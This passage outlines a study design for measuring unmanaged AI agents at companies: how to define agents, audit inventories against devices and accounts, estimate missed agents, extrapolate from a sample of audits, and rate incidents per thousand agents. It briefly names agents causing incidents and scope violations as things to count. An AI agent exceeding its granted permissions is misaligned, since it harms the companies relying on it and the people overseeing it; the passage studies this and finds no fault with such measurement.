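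The researchers would need to settle their definitions before collecting data. They could adopt Canale and Soulis's definition of an agent, which excludes nightly scripts and chatbots that only answer questions. They should record separately whether each agent is in the inventory and has an owner, reviewed permissions and monitoring, since "unmanaged" can mean that any of these is missing. They should also count confirmed harm, harmless scope violations and near misses separately.

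Auditors at each company would then compare the inventory with what is running on laptops and servers, and with the accounts, keys and OAuth permissions in the login systems. They would also need lists of the agents that run in vendors' clouds. Repeating the scans at random times would catch more of the short-lived agents, and auditors could use the overlap between the device and account searches to estimate roughly how many agents both had missed.

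Audits are expensive, so the researchers might survey all 400 companies and audit a random 100. If the audited companies had twice as many agents as they had reported, the researchers could adjust the other 300 companies' answers accordingly. The margin of error from the audits alone would be about 10 points, which is wide but meaningful.

Companies with good monitoring find more incidents, so the auditors should also search the same kinds of logs over the same period at every company. Reviewers who don't work for the company or a vendor could then decide from the records whether an agent caused each incident, and whether an ordinary script with the same credentials would have done the same damage. Using its count of agents, the study could report incidents per thousand agents, with separate rates for those that can move money, open customer records or change live systems.
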